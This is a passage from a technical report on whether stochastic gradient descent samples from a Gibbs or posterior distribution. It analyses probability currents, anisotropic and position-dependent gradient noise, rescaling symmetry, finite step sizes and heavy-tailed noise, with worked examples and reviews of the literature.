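The bracketed part and the noise would together produce the density p with no current. The remainder j is a velocity that carries probability around without changing p. Chaudhari and Soatto also assume that j has zero divergence. Since pj has zero divergence too, j must run along the contours of Φ.

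Variational inference means approximating a target distribution by minimizing the KL divergence to it. For any density q,

τ KL(q‖p) = (average of Φ under q) − τ × (entropy of q) + constant.

Chaudhari and Soatto prove that this quantity decreases as the distribution of SGD's weights evolves, and that it reaches its minimum at p. In this sense SGD "performs variational inference", but the function being averaged is Φ, not L.

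The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because any Markov process with a stationary distribution could be said to perform variational inference for its own Φ. Φ comes from the stationary distribution, and the KL divergence to that distribution never increases. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, and *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) uses an extension of it to bound the training loss under Langevin dynamics. The theorem becomes informative only with an independent way to calculate Φ. For a quadratic bowl with constant noise, the covariance equation gives Σ from A and C, and then Φ = (T/4)wᵀΣ⁻¹w, but deep networks have no comparable formula.

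### A wrong density and a nonzero current are different failures

The density determines how often a long run visits each region, and whether a recording of the run can be distinguished from the same recording played backwards depends on the current J. If J = 0, the process satisfies detailed balance, which means every move is as frequent as its reverse.

Only the stationary density bears directly on whether SGD samples from a posterior. For a given stationary density p, a circulating current changes neither the distribution of a single endpoint drawn from p nor the limit of an average over a long run. *Thermodynamics of the General Diffusion Process* (2014) accordingly counts some diffusions that violate detailed balance as being in equilibrium with a density e^(−φ).

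The current makes Φ harder to find. With J = 0, the definition of j reduces to C∇Φ = ∇L + (T/2)∇·C. If C is invertible, we can compute the slope of Φ at a point from the loss gradient and the noise near that point. Adding up these slopes along any path between two points gives their relative probability. With a current, this local calculation fails, and finding Φ generally requires solving for the density over the whole weight space.

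Both failures are easy to check in a quadratic bowl with constant noise. Strang (2024), in *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics*, gives the velocity of the probability flow, which in the notation used here is

j(w) = (½TCΣ⁻¹ − A)w.

If the current is zero for every w, then Σ = (T/2)A⁻¹C. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so A⁻¹C equals its transpose CA⁻¹, and therefore AC = CA. Conversely, if A and C commute, this Σ solves the covariance equation and the current is zero. Godrèche and Luck (2018), in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, state the condition for any linear drift, not only the gradient of a loss: the drift matrix times the noise covariance must be symmetric.

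When the drift is a gradient, A and C commute exactly when the noise is uncorrelated between any two principal axes of the bowl that have different curvatures. Under a correct statistical model, C = A, and every matrix commutes with itself, so SGD has the wrong density but no current. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, a current always comes with a density that isn't Gibbs in L, because a Gibbs density requires isotropic noise, which commutes with every matrix and so produces no current.

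Strang points out that almost all linear diffusions violate detailed balance, because detailed balance requires exact equalities that arbitrary matrices don't satisfy. It is therefore unsurprising that SGD has some current, and more useful to know how large that current is.

### An example with two weights

Let A = diag(1, 4) and C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so that both weights receive noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The formula Σᵢⱼ = TCᵢⱼ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) gives

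Σ = T[[0.5, 0.1], [0.1, 0.125]].

The Gibbs distribution exp(−2L/T) has covariance T diag(0.5, 0.125). SGD gives each weight the correct variance, and its only error is a correlation of 0.4 between the two weights, which should be uncorrelated. The KL divergence between the SGD and Gibbs distributions is just 0.09 nats.

The velocity of the probability flow is

j(w) = [[−0.286, 1.429], [−0.357, 0.286]] w,

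and the eigenvalues of this matrix are ±0.65i. Probability thus rotates clockwise around the elliptical contours of p at about 0.65 radians per unit time, which makes a full turn every 9.6 units. A unit of time is 1/η steps, so at η = 0.01 a turn takes 960 steps. The speed per unit time doesn't depend on T. Larger batches shrink the cloud, but it rotates just as fast.

A single run would not visibly orbit, because the rotation is only a slight bias in a very noisy path. Godrèche and Luck show that the covariance between the weights at one time and the weights a time s later is e^(−As)Σ in this notation. Because A is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, so these covariances are combinations of decaying exponentials and do not oscillate. Over one full turn, the correlation along the flatter axis falls by a factor of about 15,000.

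Because of that bias, the covariance between w₁ and w₂ depends on which is measured first. The covariance of w₂ now with w₁ a time s later is 0.1Te^(−s), whereas the covariance of w₁ now with w₂ a time s later is 0.1Te^(−4s). At s = 0.5 the first is 4.5 times as large as the second, and playing the recording backwards swaps the two values.

Physicists have two summaries of this asymmetry. Strang's is the signed area that the path sweeps out in the plane of two weights, counting anticlockwise area as positive. Along Hessian axes i and j, it accumulates at an average rate of

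½TCᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)/(aᵢ + aⱼ),

which is −0.15T here. The other summary is entropy production, the average rate at which evidence accumulates that the recording is running forwards and not backwards. Godrèche and Luck's formula gives 0.6 nats per unit time. After ten units, the forward reading is typically several hundred times more likely than the backward one, even though the density is almost indistinguishable from a Gibbs distribution.

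### Anisotropic noise can leave the Gibbs distribution intact

Chaudhari and Soatto state in a lemma that Φ equals the original loss, up to scale, if and only if C is a constant multiple of the identity, which is the case covered by the Gibbs benchmark.

The "only if" half holds when the noise is constant. The previous section showed this for a quadratic bowl with invertible A. It also holds for other losses if the Gibbs density decays fast enough at infinity, which can be shown by multiplying the stationarity condition by wᵢwⱼ and integrating by parts twice. If A is not invertible, the quadratic argument fails because noise along a flat direction can have any strength and still leave exp(−L/τ) unchanged, although the integral of that function is then infinite.

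When the noise changes with position, the "only if" half can be false. Take the plane with L = r²/2, where r is the distance from the origin. Let r̂ be the unit vector pointing outwards and θ̂ the unit vector pointing anticlockwise, and set

C = I + h(r)(r̂θ̂ᵀ + θ̂r̂ᵀ), with |h| < 1.

The outward and sideways components of the noise each have variance 1, and their correlation is h(r). Choosing h(r) = r²/(2 + 2r²) makes C smooth at the origin. Away from the origin, the noise is anisotropic, with variances 1 + h and 1 − h along the two directions at 45 degrees to the radius.

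Now try the Gibbs density p ∝ exp(−r²/T). The identity part of C balances the drift exactly, as in the benchmark. With g = hp, the other part leaves the current

J = −(T/2)∇·[g(r̂θ̂ᵀ + θ̂r̂ᵀ)] = −(T/2)(g′ + 2g/r)θ̂.

This current flows around each circle at constant strength, so as much probability enters any arc as leaves it. Its divergence is therefore zero, which makes the Gibbs density stationary. So Φ = L even though the noise is anisotropic and probability circulates. The velocity j = J/p also has zero divergence, so the example satisfies Chaudhari and Soatto's extra assumption.

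I know of no reason to expect minibatch noise with this particular symmetry, so the example doesn't make a Gibbs distribution likely for SGD.

 It does mean that measuring anisotropic noise is not enough to rule one out once C varies with w.

Anisotropic noise can also leave the Gibbs distribution stationary. Tsipory and colleagues note that this happens when the noise covariance is proportional to a fixed matrix P and the gradient is multiplied by the same P. The full preconditioner of Mandt, Hoffman and Blei is the case where the loss is quadratic.

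All four combinations of right or wrong density and zero or nonzero current therefore occur:

| Loss and noise | KL to the closest Gibbs distribution in L (nats) | Entropy production (nats per unit time) |
|---|---|---|
| A = diag(1, 4), C = I | 0 | 0 |
| A = diag(1, 4), C = A | 0.22 | 0 |
| A = diag(1, 4), noise correlation 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| L = r²/2, noise correlation h(r) | 0 | Positive, depends on h |

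### The shape of the noise in trained networks

Chaudhari and Soatto computed C for small networks trained on images and found that its rank was 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so the noise is far from isotropic. But low rank doesn't imply a current, since even a rank-one matrix commutes with A if its single direction is an eigenvector of A. Testing for a current requires expressing C in the Hessian's eigenbasis.

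Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) measured this in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks with plain SGD on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and compared C with the Hessian within a single layer of about 2,500 weights. In the Hessian's axes, C is mostly diagonal, with visible entries linking the few sharpest directions to the others, so the matrix looks like an arrowhead. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average absolute correlation between the noise in two of the top 100 directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of C.

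So the two matrices roughly share their axes. But the size of the commutator CA − AC, relative to the sizes of C and A, can be larger for the real C than for a randomly rotated one, which suggests much worse alignment. Zhang and colleagues explain that the commutator multiplies each off-diagonal entry by a difference in curvature, which gives the arrowhead's entries the most weight.

Neither number directly measures the current, so the approximate alignment is no reason to treat the total current as negligible. In the signed-area formula, the curvature factor (aᵢ − aⱼ)/(aᵢ + aⱼ) is at most 1 in size and is close to 1 whenever one direction is much sharper than the other, so it barely reduces the contribution of the arrowhead's entries. Weak correlations also add up. When the correlations ρᵢⱼ are small, entropy production is approximately the sum of ρᵢⱼ²(aᵢ − aⱼ)²/(aᵢ + aⱼ) over all pairs.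 The top 100 directions form 4,950 pairs, and with an average absolute correlation of 0.066 their squared correlations sum to at least 21, about the same as 86 pairs with a correlation of 0.5.

The diagonal of C matters more for the comparison with a posterior. Under the quadratic approximation, SGD's variance along Hessian axis i is TCᵢᵢ/(2aᵢ), whatever the off-diagonal entries are. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law Cᵢᵢ ∝ aᵢ^γ to the sharpest directions in each layer. Across 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and number of classes, γ ranged from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error and from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy.

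With these exponents, SGD's variance is proportional to a^(γ−1). The distribution is Gibbs only if γ = 0, and it is spherical if γ = 1. At γ = 1.4, if one direction is 100 times sharper than another, SGD's variance is about six times larger in the sharper direction, while a posterior's would be 100 times smaller. If the approximation holds, SGD in these layers is even further from the posterior's shape than in the C = A calculation.

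Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation for why noise would grow faster than curvature, starting from the Hessian hₚ of each training example's own loss. Replacing an example with a similar one from the same class slightly changes the input to the layer, and a small change in the layer's weights can reproduce that effect. The gradient therefore changes by about hₚ times the equivalent weight change. Because a covariance is an average of products of two such changes, C depends on the average of hₚ², whereas the full Hessian is the average of hₚ. They derive 1 ≤ γ ≤ 2 near a minimum from this, assuming that no example has negative curvature and that the equivalent weight changes are small and roughly isotropic.

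They attribute the difference between the two losses to a correlation under cross-entropy, where examples whose Hessians have a larger top eigenvalue also tend to align better with the sharp directions of the full Hessian. Under both losses, this top eigenvalue dominates each example's Hessian. Replacing the top eigenvalues with their mean pulled γ towards 1 for cross-entropy and changed little for squared error. Why cross-entropy creates this correlation remains open.

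Zhang and colleagues argue that the identity C = A for correct models cannot hold for a classifier whose training inputs each have one fixed label, because the network would have to give every label a probability of 1, which requires infinite weights. This objection is strongest for networks that can memorize their labels. For a small, correct model with plenty of data, C = A remains a good approximation. Huang and Deng also warn that near a minimum C is close to the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the observed labels and is often a poor substitute for the true Fisher information.

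*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in its setting, the noise variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constant factors. This is consistent with γ near 1 but does not rule out a current. In the two-weight example, the noise variance in every direction is between 0.17 and 1.08 times the curvature, yet C and A do not commute.

Measurements on SGD may not carry over to other optimizers. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) compared the direction of weight updates with the top Hessian eigenvectors. SGD's updates had the strongest alignment, while the alignment for Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, stayed around 0.05. The paper measured the alignment of the updates rather than of their noise covariance, but the result gives little reason to assume that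 Adam's noise has the same shape as SGD's.

### Looking for the current in a long run

Chaudhari and Soatto also argue that the most likely trajectories of SGD are closed loops, the "limit cycles" of their title, because j has zero divergence and does not reduce the variational objective. But zero divergence doesn't guarantee closed loops. With four weights, a flow that rotates one pair at speed 1 and the other at speed √2 has zero divergence, yet a point that moves in both planes never returns to its start. The ellipses in the two-weight example do close, but they aren't limit cycles in the usual sense of isolated loops, and nothing draws a run onto any particular ellipse.

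For evidence, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small fully connected network for 10⁵ epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST images shrunk to 7×7 pixels. They computed the Fourier transform of the weight changes between successive epochs and the autocorrelation of the weights. They found low-frequency components, whereas independent random changes would have a flat spectrum, and long-lasting autocorrelations. They attributed both to slow periodic motion driven by j.

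These tests show that the weights did not move by independent random steps, but they are poorly suited to detecting a current. In the linear theory, the autocovariance averaged over all D weights is Tr(e^(−As)Σ)/D. In the Hessian's axes, this trace depends only on the diagonal entries of C, not on the off-diagonal entries that create the current. A reversible process and a circulating one can therefore have exactly the same average autocovariance and average power spectrum.

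The results could have other explanations. Nearly flat directions, in which the weights relax very slowly, produce long autocorrelations without any current. Weights that are still drifting slowly along a valley produce low-frequency components. The runs also used momentum, which causes its own oscillations, but at a typical setting these die out within tens of steps, too quickly to matter over many epochs.

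Signed area is a more direct test because it depends on the order of events. Strang proves that for linear diffusions, a weighted norm of the area rates detects a current more efficiently than any other statistic in a broad class, and that it estimates entropy production. Strang also warns that even a reversible process sweeps out some net area in a finite recording, so the measured rate must be large compared with its sampling error. One could track SGD along two Hessian directions with different curvatures and correlated noise, then compare the area with the predicted value, ½TCᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)/(aᵢ + aⱼ), which has no free parameters.

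*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports evidence from a much larger network, an 18-layer image classifier called ResNet-18, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The paper solves the dynamics of linear regression exactly and finds that a modified loss and probability currents together drive the motion. The currents cause oscillations in phase space, the joint space of weights and their velocities. The paper then identifies predictions of this theory in the ResNet-18. Networks kept moving long after their performance had converged, and the distance they travelled grew as a power of the number of updates.

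However, a current in phase space does not rule out a tempered posterior over the weights. A damped spring in a heat bath oscillates, so probability circulates between position and velocity, but its positions still follow an exact Gibbs distribution. The measured exponents γ are much stronger evidence against a tempered posterior than such a current is.

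## Noise that changes with position: power-law tails, symmetry and finite steps

With a single weight, probability can't circulate, because probability that moves right along a line has no other path back. If a stationary density falls to zero at both ends, its current must therefore be zero everywhere. Even so, SGD usually doesn't recover a Gibbs distribution in this case, because the gradient noise changes as the weight moves.

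### The density in one dimension

Setting J = 0 in the Fokker–Planck equation for one weight gives (Cp)′ = −(2/T)L′p. The right side equals −(2/T)(L′/C) times Cp, so this is an equation for the product Cp, and its solution gives

p(w) ∝ (1/C(w)) exp(−(2/T) ∫ L′(w)/C(w) dw).

If C is constant, this is the Gibbs benchmark. Otherwise the noise enters in two places. Inside the integral it rescales the slope, so a given slope confines the weight less where the noise is strong. The factor 1/C then favours quiet regions. On a level stretch of loss, a run spends four times as long in a region with a quarter of the noise variance. The density peaks where L′ = −(T/2)C′, which is off the minimum of L, on the quieter side. (The implicit potential of the previous section is ∫L′/C + (T/2) log C here.)

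Substituting exp(−L/τ) for p gives C = 2τ/T + K exp(L/τ) for some constant K. The stationary distribution can therefore be a Gibbs distribution only if the noise is constant (K = 0) or depends exponentially on the loss.

Regression noise isn't like that. Fit y by wx with the loss (wx − y)². The gradient for one example is 2x(wx − y), whose variance is a quadratic function of w. Write C(w) = 4q(w), with

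q(w) = Vw² − 2Kw + M, where V = Var[x²], K = Cov(x², xy) and M = Var[xy].

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact stationary density of the diffusion when q is never zero:

p(w) ∝ q(w)^(−1 − E[x²]/(2TV)) · exp(−κ arctan((Vw − K)/√Δ)).

Here Δ = VM − K² and κ = (K E[x²] − V E[xy])/(TV√Δ). The arctangent is bounded, so only the first factor matters far from the minimum, and the density falls as

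|w|^(−2 − E[x²]/(TV)).

This is a power law whose exponent depends on T = η/S. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch makes the tail heavier. At T = E[x²]/V, the average squared error becomes infinite, although the density still exists.

Suppose x is a standard normal variable and y = x + ε, where ε is also standard normal. The arctangent term then drops out, leaving

p(w) ∝ (1 + 2(w − 1)²)^(−1 − 1/(4T)).

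This is a rescaled Student's t distribution with 1 + 1/(2T) degrees of freedom. With a flat prior, every tempered posterior for this problem is Gaussian, because the loss is exactly quadratic. At T = 0.001, the t distribution has 501 degrees of freedom and is practically indistinguishable from a Gaussian. At T = 0.1, it has six, and w lies more than five standard deviations from its mean about 1,500 times as often as it would under a Gaussian.

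The diffusion only approximates the far tail, because it replaces the true noise with Gaussian noise. The actual update multiplies the error w − 1 by 1 − 2ηs, where s is the batch average of x², and then adds a random amount that doesn't depend on w. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, analyse such random recurrences in discrete time. They prove that if the inputs can take any value, every stationary distribution of SGD for least squares has a heavy tail. Light tails require restricted inputs and a small enough step.

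A real dataset is finite, so both cases can occur. With η = 0.1 and batches of one, an example with x² above 10 increases the error. The square of a standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 640 draws, so a dataset of 1,000 examples probably contains such an example, and the weight then has a power-law tail. With batches of 100 different examples from the same data, the average of x² never gets near 10 and the tail is light.

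For normally distributed inputs with no bound on their size, the probability of an error above t falls as t^(−α), where α is the positive exponent for which the average of |1 − 2ηs|^α is 1. With η = 0.1 and S = 1, α is about 8.3, whereas the diffusion approximation gives 6.

### Three algorithms on one loss

The variation of noise with position has a larger effect when different weights compute the same function. For example, the smallest two-layer network multiplies its input x by u and then by w, with the loss (uwx − y)². Its output depends on the weights only through their product uw, so the network has the same rescaling symmetry as a ReLU unit.

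Let g be the batch average of 2x(uwx − y), the derivative of the loss with respect to the product. By the chain rule, the gradient is wg for u and ug for w. One SGD step sends u to u − ηwg and w to w − ηug. Squaring both and subtracting, the terms in 2ηuwg cancel, which leaves

u² − w² → (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²).

Ziyin and colleagues prove the continuous-time version and call it the law of balance:

d(u² − w²)/dt = −T · Var[∂ℓ/∂(uw)] · (u² − w²),

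where ℓ is the loss on one example. No Brownian term appears in this equation. The random part of the gradient always points along (w, u), at right angles to the curve on which uw is constant, so to first order the noise cannot move the weights along that curve.

The same loss therefore gives three different long-run behaviours:

| Algorithm | What happens to u² − w² | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
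| Gradient descent with tiny steps | Stays constant | Stops where its starting curve meets the valley |
| Gradient descent plus isotropic noise | Spreads without limit | No stationary distribution |
| SGD with noisy labels | Decays to zero | Settles on \|u\| = \|w\| |

With isotropic noise of variance Tc per unit time in each weight, the variance of u² − w² grows at a rate of 4Tc times the average of u² + w². The flat-prior Gibbs distribution does not exist for this loss. When Ziyin and colleagues simulated all three algorithms, SGD had settled after 500 steps, while the version with added noise was still spreading along the valley.

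The SGD result holds for any T above zero, but SGD can take a very long time to reach the balanced solution. In the example with y = x + ε, the variance in the law is 4 once uw is close to 1, and u² − w² shrinks by a factor of e every S/(4η²) steps. This takes 2,500 steps at η = 0.1 and S = 100, but 2.5 million at η = 0.01 and S = 1,000. A run of realistic length can therefore end anywhere between the gradient-descent solution and the balanced one.

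Weight decay makes the posterior proper, but it still differs from SGD's limiting distribution. The posterior has positive density over the whole plane, while SGD's limit lies on the lines |u| = |w|, which have no area. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between the two is infinite in both directions, and conclude that using SGD to approximate a posterior may be inappropriate for models with such symmetries.

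An infinite divergence need not mean a large difference in predictions. All points on the valley compute the same function, so predictions depend only on the distribution of uw. But curvature does vary along the valley. The one nonzero curvature at a minimum is 2(u² + w²), so when SGD moves from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1), the flattest point, it lowers the curvature from 8.5 to 4. The local learning coefficient λ is 1/2 everywhere on the valley, so it doesn't capture SGD's tendency to move to the flattest point.

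For layers with many weights, rescaling symmetry leads to

d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = T(Tr Cᵤ − Tr C_w),

where Cᵤ and C_w are the gradient covariances of the two sets of weights. The stationary condition is equal gradient noise in both, which need not mean equal norms. Ziyin and colleagues apply the law to ReLU units and to the query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on noisy synthetic data, the noise terms came into balance while the norms of the layers balanced only approximately.

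The noisy labels are essential for reaching balance. If y equals x exactly, g vanishes for every example once uw = 1, and u² − w² stops changing. A network that fits its whole training set can therefore stop before reaching balance.

### What more layers add

Once |u| = |w|, the two-layer model has only one free quantity, v = uw, so the one-dimensional formula applies again. In the running example, the density scales as v^(1/(6T) − 3/2) for small positive v.

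This density vanishes at zero when T is below 1/9. When T is between 1/9 and 1/3, it becomes infinite at zero, but its integral stays finite. When T is above 1/3, the integral diverges, and the only stationary distribution has all its probability at u = w = 0, where the network predicts zero for every input. Ziyin and colleagues give the general threshold as T = E[xy]/Var[xy]. A correction for finite steps lowers the 1/3 threshold to 1/4 with batches of one. Plain regression on the same data has no such transition at any T.

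T = 1/3 is far above ordinary settings, but the threshold is lower when the signal is weak. If y = 0.001x + ε, the threshold is about 0.001, which is the value of T at η = 0.1 and S = 100. At that setting, the two-layer model would fail to learn a relation that regression could still represent.

As T rises to its critical value, the spread of v shrinks to zero, whereas a Gibbs distribution normally widens as it gets hotter. Ziyin and colleagues call this fluctuation inversion. Even well below the critical value, the most probable v isn't the minimizer of the loss. In the example, the most probable v is about 1 − 3T for small T, so at T = 0.01 the most likely slope is 3% too small.

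The long-run distribution can also depend on the starting point, which physicists call broken ergodicity. If all the weights start at zero, they stay there, so any mixture of that state with the density for positive v is also stationary. In a wider model that sums several products uᵢwᵢ, the starting point matters in more ways. Products with the wrong sign shrink to zero, and the ratio between any two remaining products stays fixed. If each product has three or more factors, the remaining products become equal instead. A posterior does not depend on where an algorithm started, so SGD in these models cannot be sampling from one, however long it runs.

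These results are exact only for linear models with a scalar input, but the effect on signs also appeared in a small nonlinear test by Ziyin and colleagues. The one-layer model, tanh(vx), sometimes learned the wrong sign, while the two-layer model, w tanh(ux), never did.

One of their conclusions depends on continuous time. A product of F factors, with F at least 2, has a density that falls as v^(−5 + 3/F) for any T, so the average squared error stays finite. They offer this as a reason networks can train stably at the largest learning rate that doesn't diverge. But for u = w the loss grows as u⁴, and discrete steps can overshoot on a loss that steep. With η = 0.1 and x² = 1, a step makes u larger instead of smaller once v exceeds about 10, so the diffusion doesn't reliably describe the tail beyond that point.

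### Finite steps and fluctuating curvature

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, start from the discrete update itself. They treat SGD as plain gradient descent on a loss that changes with every batch. If pₖ is the density after k steps, expanding the effect of one more step in powers of η gives

pₖ₊₁ − pₖ = η∇·(pₖ∇L) + (η²/2) Σᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ[(Cᵢⱼ/S + ∂ᵢL ∂ⱼL)pₖ] + terms of order η³.

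This is a time step of the usual Fokker–Planck equation plus a term containing the product ∂ᵢL ∂ⱼL. The extra term has the same power of η as the noise term but isn't divided by S, so it grows relative to the noise term as batches get larger. For a quadratic loss, it produces the term ηAΣA that the continuous covariance equation leaves out.

Their toy model adds something the earlier quadratic calculation lacked. Each batch has the loss Gw + ½Hw², where G has mean zero and variance d, and H, the curvature for that batch, has mean a and variance Γ. G and H are uncorrelated. The update is w → (1 − ηH)w − ηG, so a stationary variance v must satisfy

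v = [(1 − ηa)² + η²Γ]v + η²d, which gives v = ηd / (a(2 − ηa) − ηΓ).

The diffusion, or Langevin, approximation gives ηd/(2a − ηΓ) instead. Setting Γ = 0 in the first formula recovers the one-weight variance from the start of the report.

The Langevin formula can give a finite variance when the variance of the discrete process is infinite. In the regression example with batches of one, H = 2x², so a = 2, Γ = 8 and d = 4. At η = 0.4 the Langevin formula gives a variance of 2. In the discrete process, one step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − 0.8)² + 0.16 × 8 = 1.32, so it grows by at least 32% per step. The true variance stays finite only for learning rates below 1/3, whereas the Langevin limit is 1/2. Ignashin and colleagues show that adding the squared gradient to the diffusion coefficient corrects the Langevin result in their toy model.

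The weight can have a stationary distribution even when its variance grows. At η = 0.4 the logarithm of the factor |1 − 0.8x²| averages −0.47, so a typical step shrinks the error by more than a third. This satisfies the condition under which Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove convergence. The weight settles into a stationary distribution with infinite variance, because rare large inputs push it far away and many ordinary ones bring it back.

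Near a critical point of a real network, Ignashin and colleagues assume that the noise variance in a Hessian direction of curvature a is κ(a + ε), where κ is a constant and ε is small. They also assume that different directions fluctuate independently. Among runs that start at the same point, the variance after k steps is then

κη(a + ε) · [1 − (1 − 2ηa + η²h)^k] / (2a − ηh), with h the average of H² in that direction.

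In sharp directions, the variance levels off at about κη/2 regardless of the curvature, which gives the spherical distribution found earlier for C = A. In nearly flat directions, it grows in proportion to the number of steps k, as κη²k(a + ε).

They tested this on two models small enough to compute the whole Hessian: a network with 386 weights trained on handwritten digits, and a simplified language model that learned to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. In both, most Hessian eigenvalues were close to zero, and the largest were about 6 and 217 respectively. They launched many SGD runs from one trained point (1,000 for the digits) and found covariances that were nearly diagonal in the Hessian's eigenbasis. The variance levelled off in sharp directions and kept growing in nearly flat ones. The theory predicted the pattern across directions but not the overall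 scale, since κ is a free constant.

The larger test used a transformer with 6.6 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. It ran 50 copies from one reference point at each of three learning rates, with batches of 32, and measured the variance in the 20 sharpest directions.

| Learning rate | Steps per run | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | Langevin and discrete formulas agree within 3% |
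| 0.005 | 1,000 | Discrete formula within the measured uncertainty |
| 0.010 | 500 | Langevin value about 23% below the measured plateau |

The 23% gap is about what the earlier finite-step correction implies. With a near 50 and η = 0.01, the continuous-time variance should be 25% too small even if the curvature never fluctuated. So the experiment confirms that correction in a language model, but hardly tests the effect of Γ. It also provides little support for the claim that the plateau doesn't depend on curvature, because the 20 curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8, and even a Gibbs distribution would have varied by just 20% across them. The model was also poorly trained, with a validation loss of 6.63, and sat at a saddle. Ignashin and colleagues could not test the flat directions at this scale.

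Their claim that nearly flat directions have no stationary distribution is strictly true only where the curvature is zero or negative. Where the curvature is slightly positive, a stationary distribution exists but takes very long to reach. The difference hardly matters for a run of realistic length, because in both cases the spread along these directions depends on how long the run lasted.

Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu had earlier found that SGD's weights varied less in flatter directions, the reverse of what happens in a Gibbs distribution. Ignashin and colleagues attribute this to slow spreading too, because the noise is weak in flat directions and the runs were too short for the weights to spread out there.

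Some relations between stationary averages hold at finite step size without requiring a Gibbs distribution. In networks with normalized layers, rescaling the weights of a layer leaves its output unchanged. Earlier work treated such weights as an ideal gas and derived a thermodynamic relation that held to within about 3% in a ResNet-18. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) derives the same relation from this rescaling symmetry alone, without assuming detailed balance. So the success of a thermodynamic formula is weak evidence that SGD samples from a Gibbs distribution.

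### Where heavy-tailed gradient noise comes from

So far we have assumed that the gradient noise at any fixed w has finite variance. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this assumption may fail in deep networks. The central limit theorem makes a batch average nearly Gaussian only if the individual gradients have finite variance. If their density falls as |x|^(−α−1) with α below 2, the average approaches an α-stable distribution, which has the same power-law tail and infinite variance.

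They fitted this model to fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every configuration the estimated α was well below the Gaussian value of 2, and larger batches barely changed it. They therefore replaced the Brownian motion in the SGD equation with a Lévy process, which makes sudden jumps.

Under that equation, even the quadratic loss L = ½aw² has an α-stable stationary distribution rather than a Gibbs one. The distribution's width is proportional to a^(−1/α), and its variance is infinite, so the covariance equation has no solution. Şimşekli and colleagues note that no explicit formula for the stationary density is known for a general loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the limiting distribution of nonlinear SGD with infinite-variance noise is still unknown.

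The stable model cannot exactly describe training on a finite dataset. Such a dataset has finitely many possible batches, so the gradient at a fixed w takes finitely many values and has finite variance. The model can at best approximate the noise well over some range of sizes.

The measurements are also disputed. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes the objection that Şimşekli and colleagues pooled the noise across parameters when they should have compared it across minibatches. Pooling can create a heavy tail even when the noise in each parameter is Gaussian. Suppose 90% of the weights have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the other 10% have standard deviation 10. About 1% of the pooled values then lie more than five pooled standard deviations from zero, compared with fewer than one in a million for a single Gaussian.

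Multiplicative noise is a different explanation, since it produces power-law tails in the weights even when the data are not heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and Mahoney extend their regression result to a broad class of optimizers, including momentum and Adam. Roughly, the result requires that updates shrink distances on average but, far from the minimum, sometimes stretch them. The tail exponent then depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the spread of the data, as in the regression density.

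Recent measurements in language models fit this account. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that a small GPT trained on web text had heavy-tailed gradient noise whose average size grew in proportion to the gradient. If the noise variance near a minimum is a constant plus a multiple of the squared gradient, then for a quadratic loss C is quadratic in w, and the one-dimensional formula again gives a power law. But the measurements followed consecutive training steps, so they don't establish how the noise behaves in a stationary state.

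*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the pooling problem by taking one error norm per batch of four examples. It compares histograms of these norms, 1,239 for one dataset and 420 for another, with draws from a fitted stable model. Because it keeps only the synthetic draws that fall within the same interval as the retained data, the comparison can test the shape of the histogram but not whether the variance is infinite.

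A heavy-tailed distribution can have finite variance. The lognormal distribution, for example, has a heavy tail, but its variance and all its higher moments are finite. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that gradients passed back through a network have nearly lognormal magnitudes. These magnitudes are a different quantity from minibatch noise, so they do not show whether that noise has finite variance.

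A third explanation is that the heavy tails come from the data. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with the k-th most common word appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/k. Huang and Deng list this as a rival explanation of heavy-tailed gradients in language models, citing *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024). That paper, which is mainly about training speed, finds that gradient descent learns rare words slowly even when every step uses the full dataset, so minibatch noise cannot be the cause of the slow learning. This shows that word frequencies matter for training, but not how much of the measured tail they account for.

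*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, by Kunstner and Bach, studies a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one. The model is simple enough to work out how rare words would affect a stationary distribution. With squared error, the weights attached to a word change only when that word appears, and each appearance moves them a fraction T of the way towards the new target. The noise in a rare word's weights therefore comes in infrequent bursts and looks far from Gaussian unless the batch contains many copies of the word.

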